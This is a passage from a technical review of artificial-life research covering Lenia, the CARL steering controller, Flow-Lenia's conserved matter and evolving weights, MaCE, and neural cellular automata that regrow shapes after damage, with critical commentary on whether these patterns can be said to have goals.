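To test the effect of damage alone, the researchers paused a run without obstacles and erased part of a pattern by hand. The pattern regrew the missing part and changed direction, so damage was enough to cause the turn. Cool and colleagues found the same in untrained creatures, but here training had favoured patterns that recover and keep moving, which strengthens the case for calling the turn avoidance.

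Hamon and colleagues placed several copies of a pattern on one grid and recorded three kinds of interaction in videos, but did not count how often each occurred. Some patterns collide and remain separate, although both consist of the same matter and follow the same rule. The researchers suspect that training to limit growth produced a rule that suppresses any extra matter nearby, including matter from another pattern. Other patterns attract each other, travel together, separate briefly at an obstacle and rejoin. In a few cases, a collision produces a third pattern that also crosses obstacles. This seems to happen when one of the two has just hit a wall and is regrowing. Matter from the other pattern adds to that growth, and the surplus breaks off and develops into a complete pattern.

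None of this was part of the training, in which every pattern was alone on the grid. A rule trained for one purpose can therefore have other effects, but nobody has tested whether staying together or multiplying helps these patterns survive.

### How the researchers made a pattern follow a substance

Biological cells can move towards a chemical, and Hamon and colleagues wanted to know whether they could guide a trained pattern in a similar way without changing its rule parameters. They added another layer to hold an "attractive" substance, and an extra rule by which the substance affects the growth of matter nearby. They did not know which rule would attract a pattern, so they searched for one:

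1. A program drew extra rules at random.
2. For each rule, it moved a disk of the substance along a straight line in a grid containing one chosen trained pattern.
3. It kept the rules under which the pattern overlapped the disk at the end, a sign that it had followed.
4. A person tried these rules in a live simulation and picked those that attracted the pattern without disturbing it too much.

With a suitable rule, a user can lead the pattern around by moving the disk. The pattern still survives obstacles and collisions, and returns to its usual behaviour once the disk is gone. When the researchers tried the rule on other trained patterns, it worked for some and made others unstable. The extra growth sometimes made patterns die, explode or reproduce.

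The pattern approaches the disk only because people picked a rule that attracts it, so it would be a mistake to call this a preference. Unlike a bacterium's food, the substance does not help the pattern last longer. The experiment does show that the pattern can keep repairing itself under a steady pull in one direction. A test closer to chemotaxis would use a concentration gradient that a pattern has to climb, and researchers have since set this task in Flow-Lenia.

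### Steering by reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high reward. Applying it to cellular automata is not new. *Carle's Game* (Davis, 2021) introduced a simulator of Life-like automata in which learning programs can act on the grid, and a challenge to produce interesting patterns. Cool and colleagues mention a 2025 study by Cvjetko and others that trained such programs to guide Lenia creatures towards target states. *The Artificial Experimentalist* (Cvjetko, Hartl and colleagues, 2026) presented CARL, a controller that creates Lenia patterns and steers them.

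CARL is a neural network with about 800,000 parameters. Before each action it receives the last four states of the whole grid. It can then add or remove matter within a disk with a radius of five cells, or do nothing. Lenia's rule stays fixed, so CARL can influence a pattern only by changing cell values.

Cvjetko and colleagues first trained CARL to keep a certain total mass on the grid, with a penalty for each intervention:

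```
reward per step = − √( |M − target| / N ) − c · (1 if it intervened, otherwise 0)
```

M is the current mass, N the number of cells and c the penalty for an action. On the researchers' 64-by-64 grid with c = 0.1, one intervention is penalised as much as being 41 units off target for one step. A pattern that maintains itself needs no further interventions, so making one is often the strategy with the lowest penalty. CARL learned to do this under 85 update rules, succeeding far more often than simple procedures that add or remove matter to correct the total. When the target mass was large, it sometimes made several patterns whose masses added up to the target. To check that the patterns were stable, the researchers ran the grid for another 5,000 steps without interventions and required that the mass neither vanish nor exceed a tenth of the grid's capacity. They did not test robustness.

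They then trained a second controller to steer. Each run began with a random target direction and one of 48 patterns that the first controller had created, rotated at random. The score was the cosine of the angle between the pattern's heading and the target direction, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a right angle. They held back half the patterns and half the directions from training to test whether the skill carried over to new ones.

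| | Directions used in training | New directions |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns used in training | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| New patterns | 0.91 | 0.76 |

A cosine of 0.91 means an angle of about 24 degrees, and 0.76 means about 41 degrees. These averages cover all 200 steps of a run, including the time the pattern takes to turn. A pattern with a random heading and no steering would average about 0. Testing on new patterns barely changed the average cosine, but testing on new directions lowered it. Lenia's rule treats all directions alike, but the controller had learned only part of how a direction maps to an intervention.

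Cvjetko and colleagues report that the controller learned to redirect a pattern with a brief disturbance and then leave it alone, and the pattern kept its new heading. The controller can stop intervening because of the "partial equifinality" that Cool and colleagues described in untrained creatures, which regain their shape after a disturbance but not their old heading.

The researchers also let people use the steering controller to guide patterns through mazes whose walls were cells held at zero. The person chose the direction and could change it at any moment. The controller had no map of the maze and had never trained with changing targets, but it redirected patterns several times in one run. Some patterns disintegrated or exploded when they hit a wall. When the penalty for acting was high, the controller intervened too rarely to maintain a pattern's shape after a disturbance.

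### The search's goal, the controller's goal and the pattern's

Researchers in this field use the word "goal" for targets that belong to different systems. In Hamon and colleagues' work, a goal is a position on the grid that the search program draws before each round of training. The finished pattern cannot be trying to reach that position. Lenia's rule has no preferred direction, so rotating the starting patch by 90 degrees on a grid without obstacles would make the pattern travel at right angles to the direction of the target. The pattern also would not stop at the target, because training ended at step 50 and the pattern goes on for thousands of steps.

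CARL's goal is different because a network receives it as input and acts on it throughout the run. Changing the goal redirects the pattern without retraining, which makes the controller retargetable in Flint's sense. Cvjetko and colleagues call their framework "autotelic", meaning that the learning program generates its own goals. In practice, the program draws goals at random from a range the researchers chose, and in the maze a person supplies them.

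The best candidate for a goal of the pattern's own is its form, which regrows after an experimenter erases part of it and develops from noisy starting patches. Continued movement may be another, since training penalised patterns that fell behind. The cells that repair the pattern have no access to the target position or to CARL's target direction.

In the maze, the controller steers the pattern but generally cannot restore it after a collision disrupts it, so recovery depends mostly on the pattern. Cvjetko and colleagues did not select their patterns for robustness. Using the same controller to steer patterns trained on obstacles would show how many of the maze failures come from fragile patterns and how many from poor steering.

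## Flow-Lenia: conserved matter, food and evolving rules

Hamon and colleagues needed a training loss that penalised Lenia patterns for vanishing or filling the grid. Neither can happen in Flow-Lenia, because its rule only moves matter between cells. This makes creatures much easier to find and train, but it also makes their survival a much weaker sign of robustness.

### How the rule moves matter

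The first step is the same as in Lenia. *Flow-Lenia* keeps the ring-shaped kernels and bell-shaped growth curves, but the number they produce at each cell, U, no longer sets how fast the cell grows. It becomes the cell's affinity, which measures how strongly the cell attracts matter. Matter flows towards higher affinity and away from crowded cells:

```
F = (1 − a) ∇U − a ∇A
a = clip( (A / b)ⁿ, 0, 1 )
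```

F is the velocity of the matter in a cell, and A is the cell's density, summed over all channels. The gradients ∇U and ∇A point in the directions in which affinity and density rise fastest, and are longer where the rise is steeper. The number a sets the balance between the two terms. It reaches 1 when the density reaches b, and a larger n keeps it small until the density is closer to b.

Suppose that b = 2 and n = 2, and that affinity rises by 0.8 per cell to the right and density by 0.4 per cell in the same direction. A cell with a density of 1 has a = (1/2)² = 0.25, so F = 0.75 × 0.8 − 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.5 to the right. At other densities, the same gradients give different flows:

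| Density A | a | Flow to the right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.73 |
| 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| 2.0 | 1.00 | −0.40 |

At density b, matter flows away from denser areas regardless of affinity. This curbs the build-up of matter, as clipping does in Lenia, although a Flow-Lenia cell has no fixed upper limit on its density.

A method called reintegration tracking then moves the matter. The program shifts each cell's contents by F times the time step (0.2 in these studies) and spreads them evenly over a square 1.3 cells wide. Each cell receives the part of the square that falls on it. In the example with a density of 1, the shift is 0.1 cells to the right, so 77 per cent of the matter stays in its column, 19 per cent moves one column to the right and 4 per cent moves one column to the left. The parts add up to the whole, so the total amount of matter stays the same.

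Only differences in affinity between cells have an effect under this rule. A growth rate of −1 empties a cell in Lenia, but in Flow-Lenia a uniform affinity of −1 has no gradient, so it moves nothing. If the rule does not hold a lump together, the lump spreads out instead of vanishing.

### What random rules produce

In the 2025 version of *Flow-Lenia*, Plantec and colleagues ran 105 random sets of rule parameters in both Lenia and Flow-Lenia. Every run started from a 40-by-40 patch of random matter and lasted 150 steps. Flow-Lenia mostly produced localised patterns, while the same parameters in Lenia mostly produced an empty grid or a pattern that had spread everywhere. The researchers describe and picture this difference but do not quantify it.

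Many of these localised patterns were static or slow, while others spun, crawled like snakes, or divided and merged. The behaviour also depended on how widely the program spreads the matter it moves, a setting the researchers compare to temperature. The liveliest patterns appeared between a phase that fills the grid with spots or stripes and a phase in which matter spreads out evenly.

Papadopoulos and Guichard (2025), in *MaCE*, conserve matter in a simpler way. Their rule divides each cell's matter among nine cells, namely the cell itself and its eight neighbours, in shares proportional to exp(βU). With β = 8, the value they used for random search, a cell whose affinity is 0.1 higher than that of the other eight receives 22 per cent, and each of the others receives 10 per cent. They showed that on an ever finer grid, with matching time steps, the rule approaches a differential equation:

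```
∂A/∂t = ∇²A − 2β ∇·(A ∇U)
```

The first term is ordinary diffusion and the second is a drift towards higher affinity. Papadopoulos and Guichard think it unclear whether Flow-Lenia has such a limit, because reintegration tracking adds settings with no obvious correct scaling. They add that Flow-Lenia loses matter if the flow is too fast, unless the program caps the flow. A known limit is useful because many Lenia gliders depend on a coarse time step, but it does not guarantee that any particular creature survives on a finer grid.

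The researchers applied MaCE to Lenia, ran 100 random rules for 1,000 steps each, and judged by eye whether moving patterns appeared. They saw moving patterns in about 83 per cent of runs when the growth curves came from near the boundary between extinction and explosion in ordinary Lenia, and in about 61 per cent when they drew the parameters independently. Hamon and colleagues had found moving patterns in fewer than 0.1 per cent of parameter sets in a random search of Lenia. Hamon and colleagues used stricter criteria, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

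### Training for movement, obstacles and a chemical gradient

Plantec and colleagues also trained creatures, adjusting the rule parameters and the starting patch together. They used an evolution strategy, which tries slightly altered copies of the current settings, scores each one and shifts the settings towards the better copies. Each round used 16 copies. The first version of *Flow-Lenia* gives the score for each task:

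- Directed motion: the distance between the creature's centre of mass at the start and after 400 steps.
- Angular motion: the distance covered in the first 200 steps, plus the distance in the next 200, plus the angle between the two legs. The best result is a fast run, a U-turn and another fast run.
- Obstacles: the same distance as in directed motion, with walls at random points on a circle around the start.
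- Chemotaxis, or movement up the concentration gradient of a substance: the average concentration at the places where the creature's matter lies after 500 steps.

The strategy found good solutions to all four tasks. For directed motion, creatures with two channels of matter did well quickly, because attraction and repulsion between the channels can drive movement. Creatures with one channel took much longer to match them, in some cases 5,000 rounds.

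When the researchers applied the same procedure to plain Lenia on the directed motion task, training was unstable and every pattern it found exploded. This is probably because an explosion that spreads more to one side moves the centre of mass, and the score doesn't penalise spreading. A simple distance score was enough in Flow-Lenia but not in Lenia. Hamon and colleagues successfully trained Lenia creatures, but they used a different loss and a series of increasingly difficult targets.

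The obstacle tasks also differ. Unlike Hamon's obstacles, the walls in Flow-Lenia push matter outwards without destroying it, and five kernels let the creature sense them at a distance. Plantec and colleagues say the comparison is difficult because conservation of matter makes their creatures inherently more robust.

In the chemotaxis task, the source of the chemical was at a new random point on a circle around the start in every trial, so travelling in a fixed direction could not succeed. The score was:

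```
score = Σ (A₅₀₀ · C) / Σ A₅₀₀
```

C is the concentration at each cell and A₅₀₀ is the amount of matter there after 500 steps. If half the matter is at a concentration of 1 and half at 0.4, the score is 0.7. Five more kernels fed the chemical into the creature's affinity, and training set their parameters. The researchers report that the best creatures climb the gradient perfectly.

This behaviour is retargetable in Flint's sense, since moving the source changes where the creature goes. But it may be closer to the marble in a bowl than to a bacterium. Matter always flows towards higher affinity, so if the chemical raises affinity, each bit of matter will drift towards the source by itself. Training still matters because a growth curve peaks at one value, and if that value is too low, matter collects in a ring around the source instead of at the centre. However, the score does not require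 the matter to hold together as a creature.

An experimenter could test whether the creature's organisation helps it reach the source by scattering the same amount of matter over the same area and running the trained rule. If the loose matter reaches the source as well as the intact creature does, the organisation does not help.

### Decay, food and untrained foraging

Conserved matter gives a creature nothing to lose, so Plantec and colleagues added a version in which matter decays and eating replaces it. A separate layer of the grid holds food, and creatures can sense it through extra kernels. After the flow step, each cell changes as follows:

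```
eaten    = min( r_digest · A, food )
new A    = (matter after the flow step) + eaten − r_decay · A
new food = food − eaten
```

If matter decays by, say, 1 per cent per step, a creature that eats nothing loses half its matter in 69 steps. Matter on top of food grows while the food lasts, provided digestion is faster than decay.

In simulations with random rule parameters, the researchers saw some creatures move towards nearby food and eat it without having been trained to. Some grew and then divided into two identical creatures. Others stayed still until their mass fell below a threshold, then changed shape and began to forage. The researchers made these observations by watching simulations, and did not count how many creatures approached food or compare that number with the number expected by chance.

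If random kernels connect food to affinity, food should attract some creatures and repel others by chance. The attracted ones gain matter, so selection could favor them, but their existence is not evidence that selection has happened. To show that, one would have to test whether creatures late in a long run approach food more reliably than those at the start.

Papadopoulos and Guichard built a similar world in which decayed matter returns as food pellets, so the total stays constant. In one run of about 10,000 steps, the creatures began nearly still, each with a nucleus made of one channel of matter. As they decayed, they expelled the nucleus and became highly mobile. They then spread across the grid and reproduced as they ate. Eating brought the nucleus material back, which sometimes immobilized them until decay made them mobile again.

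This looks like hunger, and it has the form of negative feedback because losing matter leads the creature to move, moving leads it to food, and eating leads it to rest. But a shrinking creature could just as well stop moving, and a few striking runs do not show which response is more common.

The same researchers also trained a system for survival under severe decay, scoring it by its total matter at step 1,000. The result was fast-moving creatures that replicate easily. The four cases differ in what anyone selected for:

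| Behaviour | Score used in training | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Climbing a chemical gradient in Flow-Lenia | Average concentration where the matter lies | Training scores and videos |
| Foraging under severe decay in MaCE | Total matter at step 1,000 | Snapshots of the best system |
| Approaching food in Flow-Lenia with random rules | None | Observation, no counts |
| Alternating between rest and foraging in MaCE | None | Observation of individual runs |

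### Rules that travel with the matter

Matter in Flow-Lenia can carry part of the rule with it, so creatures that would need separate grids in Lenia can meet. Each cell has its own kernel weights, which determine how much each kernel contributes to the affinity there. When matter moves, its weights move too. The kernels and growth curves stay the same everywhere. Plantec and colleagues say these could also move with matter in principle, but varying the kernels from place to place would rule out the fast method for computing the weighted averages.

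When streams of matter with different weights arrive in the same cell, the program picks one stream's weights at random and applies them to all the matter in the cell. Streams that bring more matter are more likely to have their weights picked. If one stream brings 0.6 units and another brings 0.2, the odds in favor of the first are exp(0.6) to exp(0.2), or about three to two.

A species can therefore grow by converting its neighbours' matter, and without food this is the only way it can grow. A species can also disappear, even though no matter is lost.

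On one shared grid, creatures that started as identical patches of matter but with different weights developed different forms. In a run of 200,000 steps that began with 144 creatures, some species took over large areas. The researchers also saw a creature in which matter with one set of weights formed a kind of membrane around a nucleus of matter with another set, which they call a form of symbiosis.

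### Half a million steps without a fitness function

The 2025 version of *Flow-Lenia* follows such worlds for 500,000 steps, with five runs for each setting. The grid has three channels and 45 kernels, so each list has 45 weights. From time to time, a mutation adds the same random change to the weights throughout a 10-by-10 patch. The researchers compared three worlds:

- vanilla: 64 random creatures compete for a fixed amount of matter
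- dissipative: the program regularly deletes patches of matter and adds new random creatures in one corner
- food: matter decays, and creatures can eat

The researchers did not score the creatures in any of these worlds. To find out whether evolution was occurring, they treated each distinct list of weights as a species and computed two measures of evolutionary activity. The count-based measure adds a species' mass at every step it exists. The non-neutral measure counts only growth in a species' share of all matter. A rise from 10 to 15 per cent adds 0.05² = 0.0025 times the total mass, and a constant share adds nothing.

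On both measures, the dissipative world scored highest and the vanilla world lowest. But total mass changes in the dissipative and food worlds, and both measures grow with mass. When the researchers divided by total mass, the vanilla world scored highest, the food world caught up with it only towards the end, and the dissipative world came far behind. They had expected the opposite, based on theories in which dissipation and limited resources drive evolution. They suggest that such predictions depend strongly on the details of the model.

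They also plotted how the weights changed over time and found branching trees, which they take as a clear sign that some weights are fitter than others. This seems too strong. A mutation adds noise to an existing list of weights, so descendants start near their ancestors, and any process in which lineages branch and die out would produce a tree, even if only chance determined which survived. The number of species also grew less than proportionally to the mutation rate. They attribute this to competition, but random overwriting of one patch by another could have the same effect. A useful control would let matter carry labels that mutate and compete in the same way but do not affect its movement.

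Plantec and colleagues acknowledge another problem with their definition of species. Two lists that differ by a tiny amount count as separate species even if they produce identical creatures, and a single creature can contain several lists.

### Searching for ecosystems

The outcome also depends on how the program settles conflicts between weights. In *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist*, Michel, Cvjetko and colleagues (2025) compared several mixing rules, again over 500,000 steps and with everything else the same. Averaging the incoming weights produced almost no evolutionary activity, because nearly every cell ended up with its own blend. Their own "negotiation rule" produced the most activity. It favours streams that bring more matter and score well on an additional affinity map, so a small stream can win a cell if it suits the local conditions.

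With this rule, they searched for varied worlds using a method related to the diversity search that Hamon and colleagues had used for single patterns. Each target combined seven measurements of a whole simulation, including its evolutionary activity, how well its video compressed and how evenly matter was spread at several scales. Each simulation lasted 10,000 steps.

To measure coverage, the researchers divided each of the seven measurements into five ranges, giving 5⁷, or 78,125, possible combinations. The search reached 576 of them and random sampling reached 205. Both covered under 1 per cent, though many combinations are probably unreachable. The search found worlds with dense clusters that resemble bacterial colonies and large patterns that appear to feed on smaller ones. Michel and colleagues describe these visual resemblances as qualitative.

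They also started all the matter in one corner of a grid of walls and searched for worlds in which it ended up in different places. In some of these worlds, a large pattern broke into smaller, faster ones that could pass through narrow corridors. As in Hamon's work, the creatures had no access to the target position.

Finally, they re-ran 40 of the worlds at six grid sizes and seven durations, totaling 1,680 simulations. The largest grids had 36 times the area of the smallest but ended with only about four times as many distinct lists of weights (about 182 versus 47). Some of the larger grids contained coherent structures bigger than an entire small grid. These structures may be temporary, since even 320,000 steps may be too few for the largest worlds to settle.

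Michel and colleagues note that a single mutation or a small change to the starting state can substantially alter the course of a simulation. Akhtyrchenko, Katsnelson and Ustyuzhanin (2026), in *Directing Open-Ended Evolution in Artificial Life via Multi-Scale Path Divergence*, found the same sensitivity in a more controlled test. They restarted Flow-Lenia from the same state under the same rule, changing only the random numbers that settle conflicts and create mutations. The runs soon differed from one another about as much as runs under different rules.

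Their main subject is a measure of complexity that tracks small samples of matter, records how differently they move, and scores how this variety changes over short and long periods. Uniform motion and a constant mixture of two kinds of motion both score near zero. When they optimised Flow-Lenia's rules for the score, 9 of 10 optimised systems scored above the median of matched random ones, but they tested each system under the same random conditions used to optimise it.

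In all 10 optimised systems, moments when the matter was moving in more varied ways led to more divergent futures. When the researchers temporarily divided the grid into isolated blocks, 8 of 10 optimised systems showed larger lasting effects than random ones, though this could be chance (p = 0.055). They dropped two other planned claims, one that was not confirmed and one they found no way to measure.

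High scores on this measure are weak evidence of goal-directedness, since these worlds reach different outcomes from identical starting states. Individual creatures may still repair themselves reliably, but the measure does not test this.

### How much of the goal is still in the rule?

Weights that travel with matter weaken the objection that a creature's goal lies in the laws of its world. If two creatures on one grid take different forms because they carry different weights, the difference comes from their matter rather than the grid. Mutating a creature's weights changes the creature without changing the shared laws, which makes the creature retargetable. In the evolving worlds, no designer's loss function selected the creatures.

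The answer is partial because the 45 kernels and growth curves stay fixed and are shared by all creatures. Plantec and colleagues report that a simulation's general look depends heavily on them, with some settings producing creatures of many sizes and behaviours and others producing only chaotic dots. The weights work somewhat like a genome that strengthens or weakens existing processes. They are also still rule parameters, so the goal may have moved from the whole grid's rule to a local rule, not to the creature's form or activity. Researchers also chose the mixing rule that determines which weights survive, and Michel and colleagues chose theirs partly because it gave the most activity.

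In MaCE, Papadopoulos and Guichard often found dozens of types of moving creature under a single set of parameters, without any weights that travel with the matter. The differences between types must therefore come from how their matter is arranged. The creatures were stable over time and fluctuated only on contact with others. This makes MaCE a promising setting for damaging two patterns under one rule and checking whether each regains its own form, but the study does not include that test.

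### When survival is cheap

Conservation guarantees most of what a pattern needed to pass Hamon and colleagues' obstacle test, since its matter can neither vanish nor multiply. A puddle keeps its water too, and nobody would call it robust for that reason. A fair test of a Flow-Lenia creature has to ask whether it keeps its form, its behaviour or its weights. The ways a creature can fail depend on the version:

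| Failure | Lenia | Flow-Lenia, one rule | With travelling weights | With weights, decay and food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its matter vanishes | Yes | No | No | Yes, by starving |
| It grows without limit | Yes | No | No | No, food limits it |
| It loses its form | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Another species converts it | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Conservation also makes it harder for a creature to regrow after damage. If an experimenter erases half of a Lenia creature, the remaining cells can create new matter and fill the gap. Half of a Flow-Lenia creature has half the matter, so without food it cannot regrow to its old size. It might form a smaller version of the original, but Plantec and colleagues found creatures whose characteristics change with their mass, so some halves would probably turn into something else.

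The versions of Flow-Lenia with decay come closest to the precariousness that Barandiaran and colleagues require for a system to have norms of its own. In these versions a creature must keep finding food or lose its matter, so more food is better for it, whatever measure an observer chooses. An experimenter could test whether creatures regulate their behaviour accordingly by removing a quarter of a well-fed creature's matter and comparing its movements with those of an undamaged copy facing the same food. If the damaged creature seeks food more actively until it regains its former mass and shape, and then stops, its activity depends on its own condition. If both move in the same way, the creature only follows the food gradient and eats as a side effect.

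## Neural cellular automata trained to regrow a shape after damage

Half of a Flow-Lenia creature cannot regrow to its full size without food, because the rule conserves matter. A neural cellular automaton (NCA) does not conserve matter, so a remnant can rebuild the whole pattern under a suitable rule. Researchers obtain such rules by training the small neural network that serves as the update rule. *Growing Neural Cellular Automata* (Mordvintsev, Randazzo and colleagues, 2020) set out a design that most later studies have kept. It presents the design as a model of morphogenesis, the process by which an organism takes shape.

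### One update, step by step

The grid has 64 by 64 cells, and each cell holds 16 numbers, called channels. The first three are the amounts of red, green and blue in its colour. The fourth, alpha, should be 1 where the picture has something and 0 in the background. The other 12 are hidden channels. Training determines what they do, and the researchers compare them to concentrations of signalling chemicals.

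At every step, a program does the following for each cell:

1. It collects 48 numbers, known as the perception vector. These are the cell's own 16 channels and, for each channel, an estimate of how steeply the value rises from left to right and from top to bottom.
2. It feeds the 48 numbers into the network. A first layer computes 128 weighted sums and sets the negative ones to zero. A second layer combines these into 16 outputs.
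3. It adds the outputs to the cell's 16 channels, but only with a probability of one half. Otherwise the cell skips this update.
4. It applies the alive mask, which sets all 16 channels to zero if neither the cell nor any of its eight neighbours has an alpha above 0.1.

The two layers have 48 × 128 + 128 × 16 = 8,192 weights, and every cell uses the same ones. The estimates of steepness come from fixed weights called Sobel filters, which are standard in image processing:

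```
left to right      top to bottom
−1   0  +1         −1  −2  −1
−2   0  +2          0   0   0
−1   0  +1         +1  +2  +1
```

A cell on the left edge of a body might have alpha 0 in the three cells to its left and 1 in the three cells to its right. The first filter then gives 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, and the second gives 0 because the rows above and below are the same. The cell can detect from this that the body lies to its right. But a cell on the edge of the head may get the same readings as one on the edge of a foot, and they can then be distinguished only by their colour and hidden channels.

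The model skips cell updates at random because cells in a body have no shared clock. The alive mask lets a pattern spread only from living cells, by at most one cell per step, and prevents empty cells from storing hidden information.

### What training rewards

A run starts from a seed, a single cell with alpha and the hidden channels at 1 and the colours at 0. After a number of steps, the program compares the four visible channels with the target picture:

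```
loss = average over cells and visible channels of (state − target)²
```

The loss ignores the hidden channels, so they can take any values that help. The program then adjusts the weights by backpropagation through the whole run. *A New Kind of Network?* (Spitznagel and Keuper, 2026), a review that includes a new implementation of the method, uses runs of 64 to 96 steps. Information needs at least 32 steps to travel from the centre of a grid 64 cells wide to its edge, so a run allows at most two or three such trips.

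### Three training regimes

Mordvintsev and colleagues first trained rules only to grow the picture from the seed. When they ran the trained patterns for longer than in training, some died out, some kept growing and some happened to be almost stable. Training had scored the patterns only during a short window of time.

The second regime uses a pool of 1,024 states, all of them seeds at first. Each training step draws 32 states from the pool and replaces the one with the highest loss with a fresh seed, so that the rule can still grow the picture from a seed. The program runs the 32 states forward, adjusts the weights and puts the end states back into the pool. Later steps may draw these states again, and patterns trained this way persist.

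The researchers then damaged three such patterns, removing different halves or cutting a square out of the middle. The lizard regrew well, although its training had included no deliberate damage, but the other patterns responded differently. Mordvintsev and colleagues note that this training regime does not rule out runaway growth, no response or self-destruction.

In the third regime, the program also erases a random circle from some of the states it draws. "Growing Neural Cellular Automata" describes a version in which the program draws eight states at each training step, replaces the worst with the starting seed and damages the three best. The patterns then regrow much more reliably, even after rectangular cuts, which training did not include.

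### Why the pool turns the picture into an attractor

The difference between the regimes is easiest to see if F stands for one whole training run of, say, 80 steps:

```
growing:       F(seed) ≈ picture
persisting:    F(seed) ≈ picture,  F(F(seed)) ≈ picture,  F(F(F(seed))) ≈ picture, ...
regenerating:  the same, and  F(picture with a hole) ≈ picture
```

The first condition only requires the grid to match the picture at the right moment. The second also requires it to match after two runs, three runs and so on. Training on very long runs could enforce this directly, but backpropagation would have to keep every step in memory. The pool avoids the need for such long runs by starting each run where an earlier one stopped.

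If the program reseeded one of its 32 states at random in each round, then after enough training an average state in the pool would be 32 runs old, or about 2,500 steps, while each round of backpropagation would still cover only 80 steps. The program actually reseeds the worst state, so states close to the picture tend to last even longer.

For the picture to be an attractor, it must persist and nearby states must move towards it. Training from the pool encourages this because the pool's states are imperfect. Early in training the pool fills with half-grown and misshapen lizards, and the loss falls only if the rule improves them. Later the errors are small, and training favours rules that shrink them. This probably explains why the lizard could regrow without deliberate damage in training, since a lizard with a piece missing resembles one that is still growing. Erasing circles from the lizards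 during training adds more kinds of incomplete state and so widens the basin of attraction.

Spitznagel and Keuper measured the effect of the pool by training the same design with and without it. They scored repair as the share of the lost quality that a pattern regains:

```
recovery = (final − damaged) / (before − damaged) × 100%
```

Each term is the pattern's distance from the target picture, as measured by a separate network trained on images. If the distance is 0.05 before the damage, 0.25 just after it and 0.07 at the end, recovery is 90 per cent. Recovery was 59 per cent with the pool and −196 per cent without it. The negative figure means that the pattern moved further from the target after the damage, by about twice the distance the damage itself had added.

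The negative figure probably reflects drift as well as a failure to repair. The final measurement came at step 449, far beyond the 64 to 96 steps of training, and patterns trained without a pool often drift by then even without damage. Measuring an undamaged copy at the same step would separate the two effects.

The pool also helps when the target is not a picture. Spitznagel and Keuper trained an NCA to classify photographs into ten categories, with each cell making its own estimate of the category. Without a pool, accuracy fell from 44 per cent during the trained period to 8 per cent by step 300, no better than guessing. With a pool, it rose from 41 to 46 per cent.

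### Early experiments with machines and robots

Several studies from 2021 tested whether the method works beyond flat pictures. Sudhakaran, Grbic and colleagues (2021), in *Growing 3D Artefacts and Functional Machines with Neural Cellular Automata*, grew structures from the video game Minecraft, in which some blocks push or pull others, so a suitable arrangement of blocks can move. One machine was a "caterpillar" of 137 blocks. When the researchers cut it in half, a rule trained with damage regrew 99 per cent of the blocks, compared with 30 per cent for a rule trained without damage.

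A tree partly regrew even without training on damage. Trees may be easier to regrow because a few misplaced leaves do no harm, whereas a machine can stop working if one piston is missing. The 99 per cent figure is a count of blocks, so it doesn't show whether the repaired caterpillar crawls. Sudhakaran and colleagues acknowledge that an NCA trained only on reconstruction would not learn what makes a machine work.

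The gap between shape and function is clearer in *Regenerating Soft Robots through Neural Cellular Automata* (Horibe, Walker and Risi, 2021). The researchers used evolutionary search instead of gradient descent to find rules that grow simulated soft robots, and scored each robot by how far it moved. They then removed one side from each of three robots. The rules that had grown the robots failed to regrow them, so the researchers evolved a second rule for each robot only for repair.

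They suspect that their simple search got stuck at mediocre solutions. The score may also matter, since it rewarded only movement after ten steps of growth, so the original rules were not selected for restoring anything. With the second rule, a three-legged robot regained its original form except for one cell, but less than half of its original movement. The missing cell had apparently kept it from spinning. The robot's similarity score of 728 out of 729 does not reflect the lost movement, and it is also generous because it counts the empty cells around the robot as matches.

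Variengien, Pontes-Filho and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Self-Organized Control*, trained an NCA to balance a pole on a moving cart. Eight cells on a 32-by-32 grid receive measurements such as the pole's angle, and two others hold the estimated value of pushing left or right. During training, the researchers overwrote a circle of cells with random numbers in half of the grids in the pool. They tested one trained model 100 times under each condition:

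| Condition | Average number of steps balanced |
|---|---|
| No damage | 13,273 |
| Damage at the point in the cycle used in training | 2,598 |
| Damage at any time | 392 |

The last condition was the hardest because damage could occur just before the program read the output cells, leaving no time for repair. During training, the grid always had at least 50 steps to recover. Damage was half as frequent in the last condition as in the second, yet balance lasted only about a seventh as long.

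The loss for this grid scored the two output cells and penalised extreme values elsewhere, without using a target picture. The cells still settled within about 50 steps into a stable spatial arrangement, which differed between trained models and re-formed after damage. An NCA can therefore restore an arrangement that its designers never specified, if its output depends on that arrangement.

### Recovery under different kinds of perception

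Spitznagel and Keuper made the most systematic measurements. They trained a single rule to draw five emojis, using a label broadcast to every cell to select which one. They compared six ways for cells to sense their surroundings. At step 149 they either erased a circle of cells or switched the label to another emoji, which they call a mutation. They measured the result 300 steps later.

| How cells sense their surroundings | Weights | Recovery after damage | Recovery after label switch | Final distance from picture after damage |
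|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed Sobel filters | 8,000 | 84.9% | 93.6% | 0.144 |
| Learned 3×3 filters | 23,000 | 58.7% | 95.8% | 0.128 |
| Learned 3×3 filters with movable sampling points | 27,000 | 96.2% | 98.3% | 0.041 |
| Learned 5×5 filters | 51,000 | 89.6% | 98.3% | 0.042 |
| Learned 3×3 filters plus spread-out 5×5 filters | 71,000 | 98.3% | 99.6% | 0.005 |
| Attention over 3×3 cells | 80,000 | 85.8% | 95.1% | 0.026 |

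Attention lets a network weight each neighbour according to its contents. Spitznagel and Keuper conclude that regrowth consistently improves as perception becomes more expressive, but the table only partly supports this. The best design has the widest view, but the fixed Sobel filters recover far more than the learned 3×3 filters, and the movable filters recover more than the larger 5×5 filters.

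The rule with Sobel filters got a much higher recovery score than the rule with learned 3×3 filters, partly because the score compares each pattern with its own condition before the damage. The Sobel rule never drew the emojis very accurately, so it had less to regain. It ended slightly farther from the target than the rule with learned filters, and this final distance is a better guide to what a viewer would see.

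Switching the label makes the pattern change into a different emoji without retraining. The rule is therefore retargetable in Flint's sense, but only among the five emojis it was trained on, and the target is chosen from outside the pattern. Recovery was higher after a switch than after damage for all six designs. This may be because every cell stays alive and receives the new label at once, whereas an erased region has to regrow from its edges.

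Spitznagel and Keuper also tested ordinary networks of similar size that produce the whole picture in one pass. These scored between 99 and 100 per cent after both damage and label switches, although they have no cells that grow or repair anything. A system can therefore get a high recovery score without doing anything that resembles regeneration.

### Repair without a fixed picture

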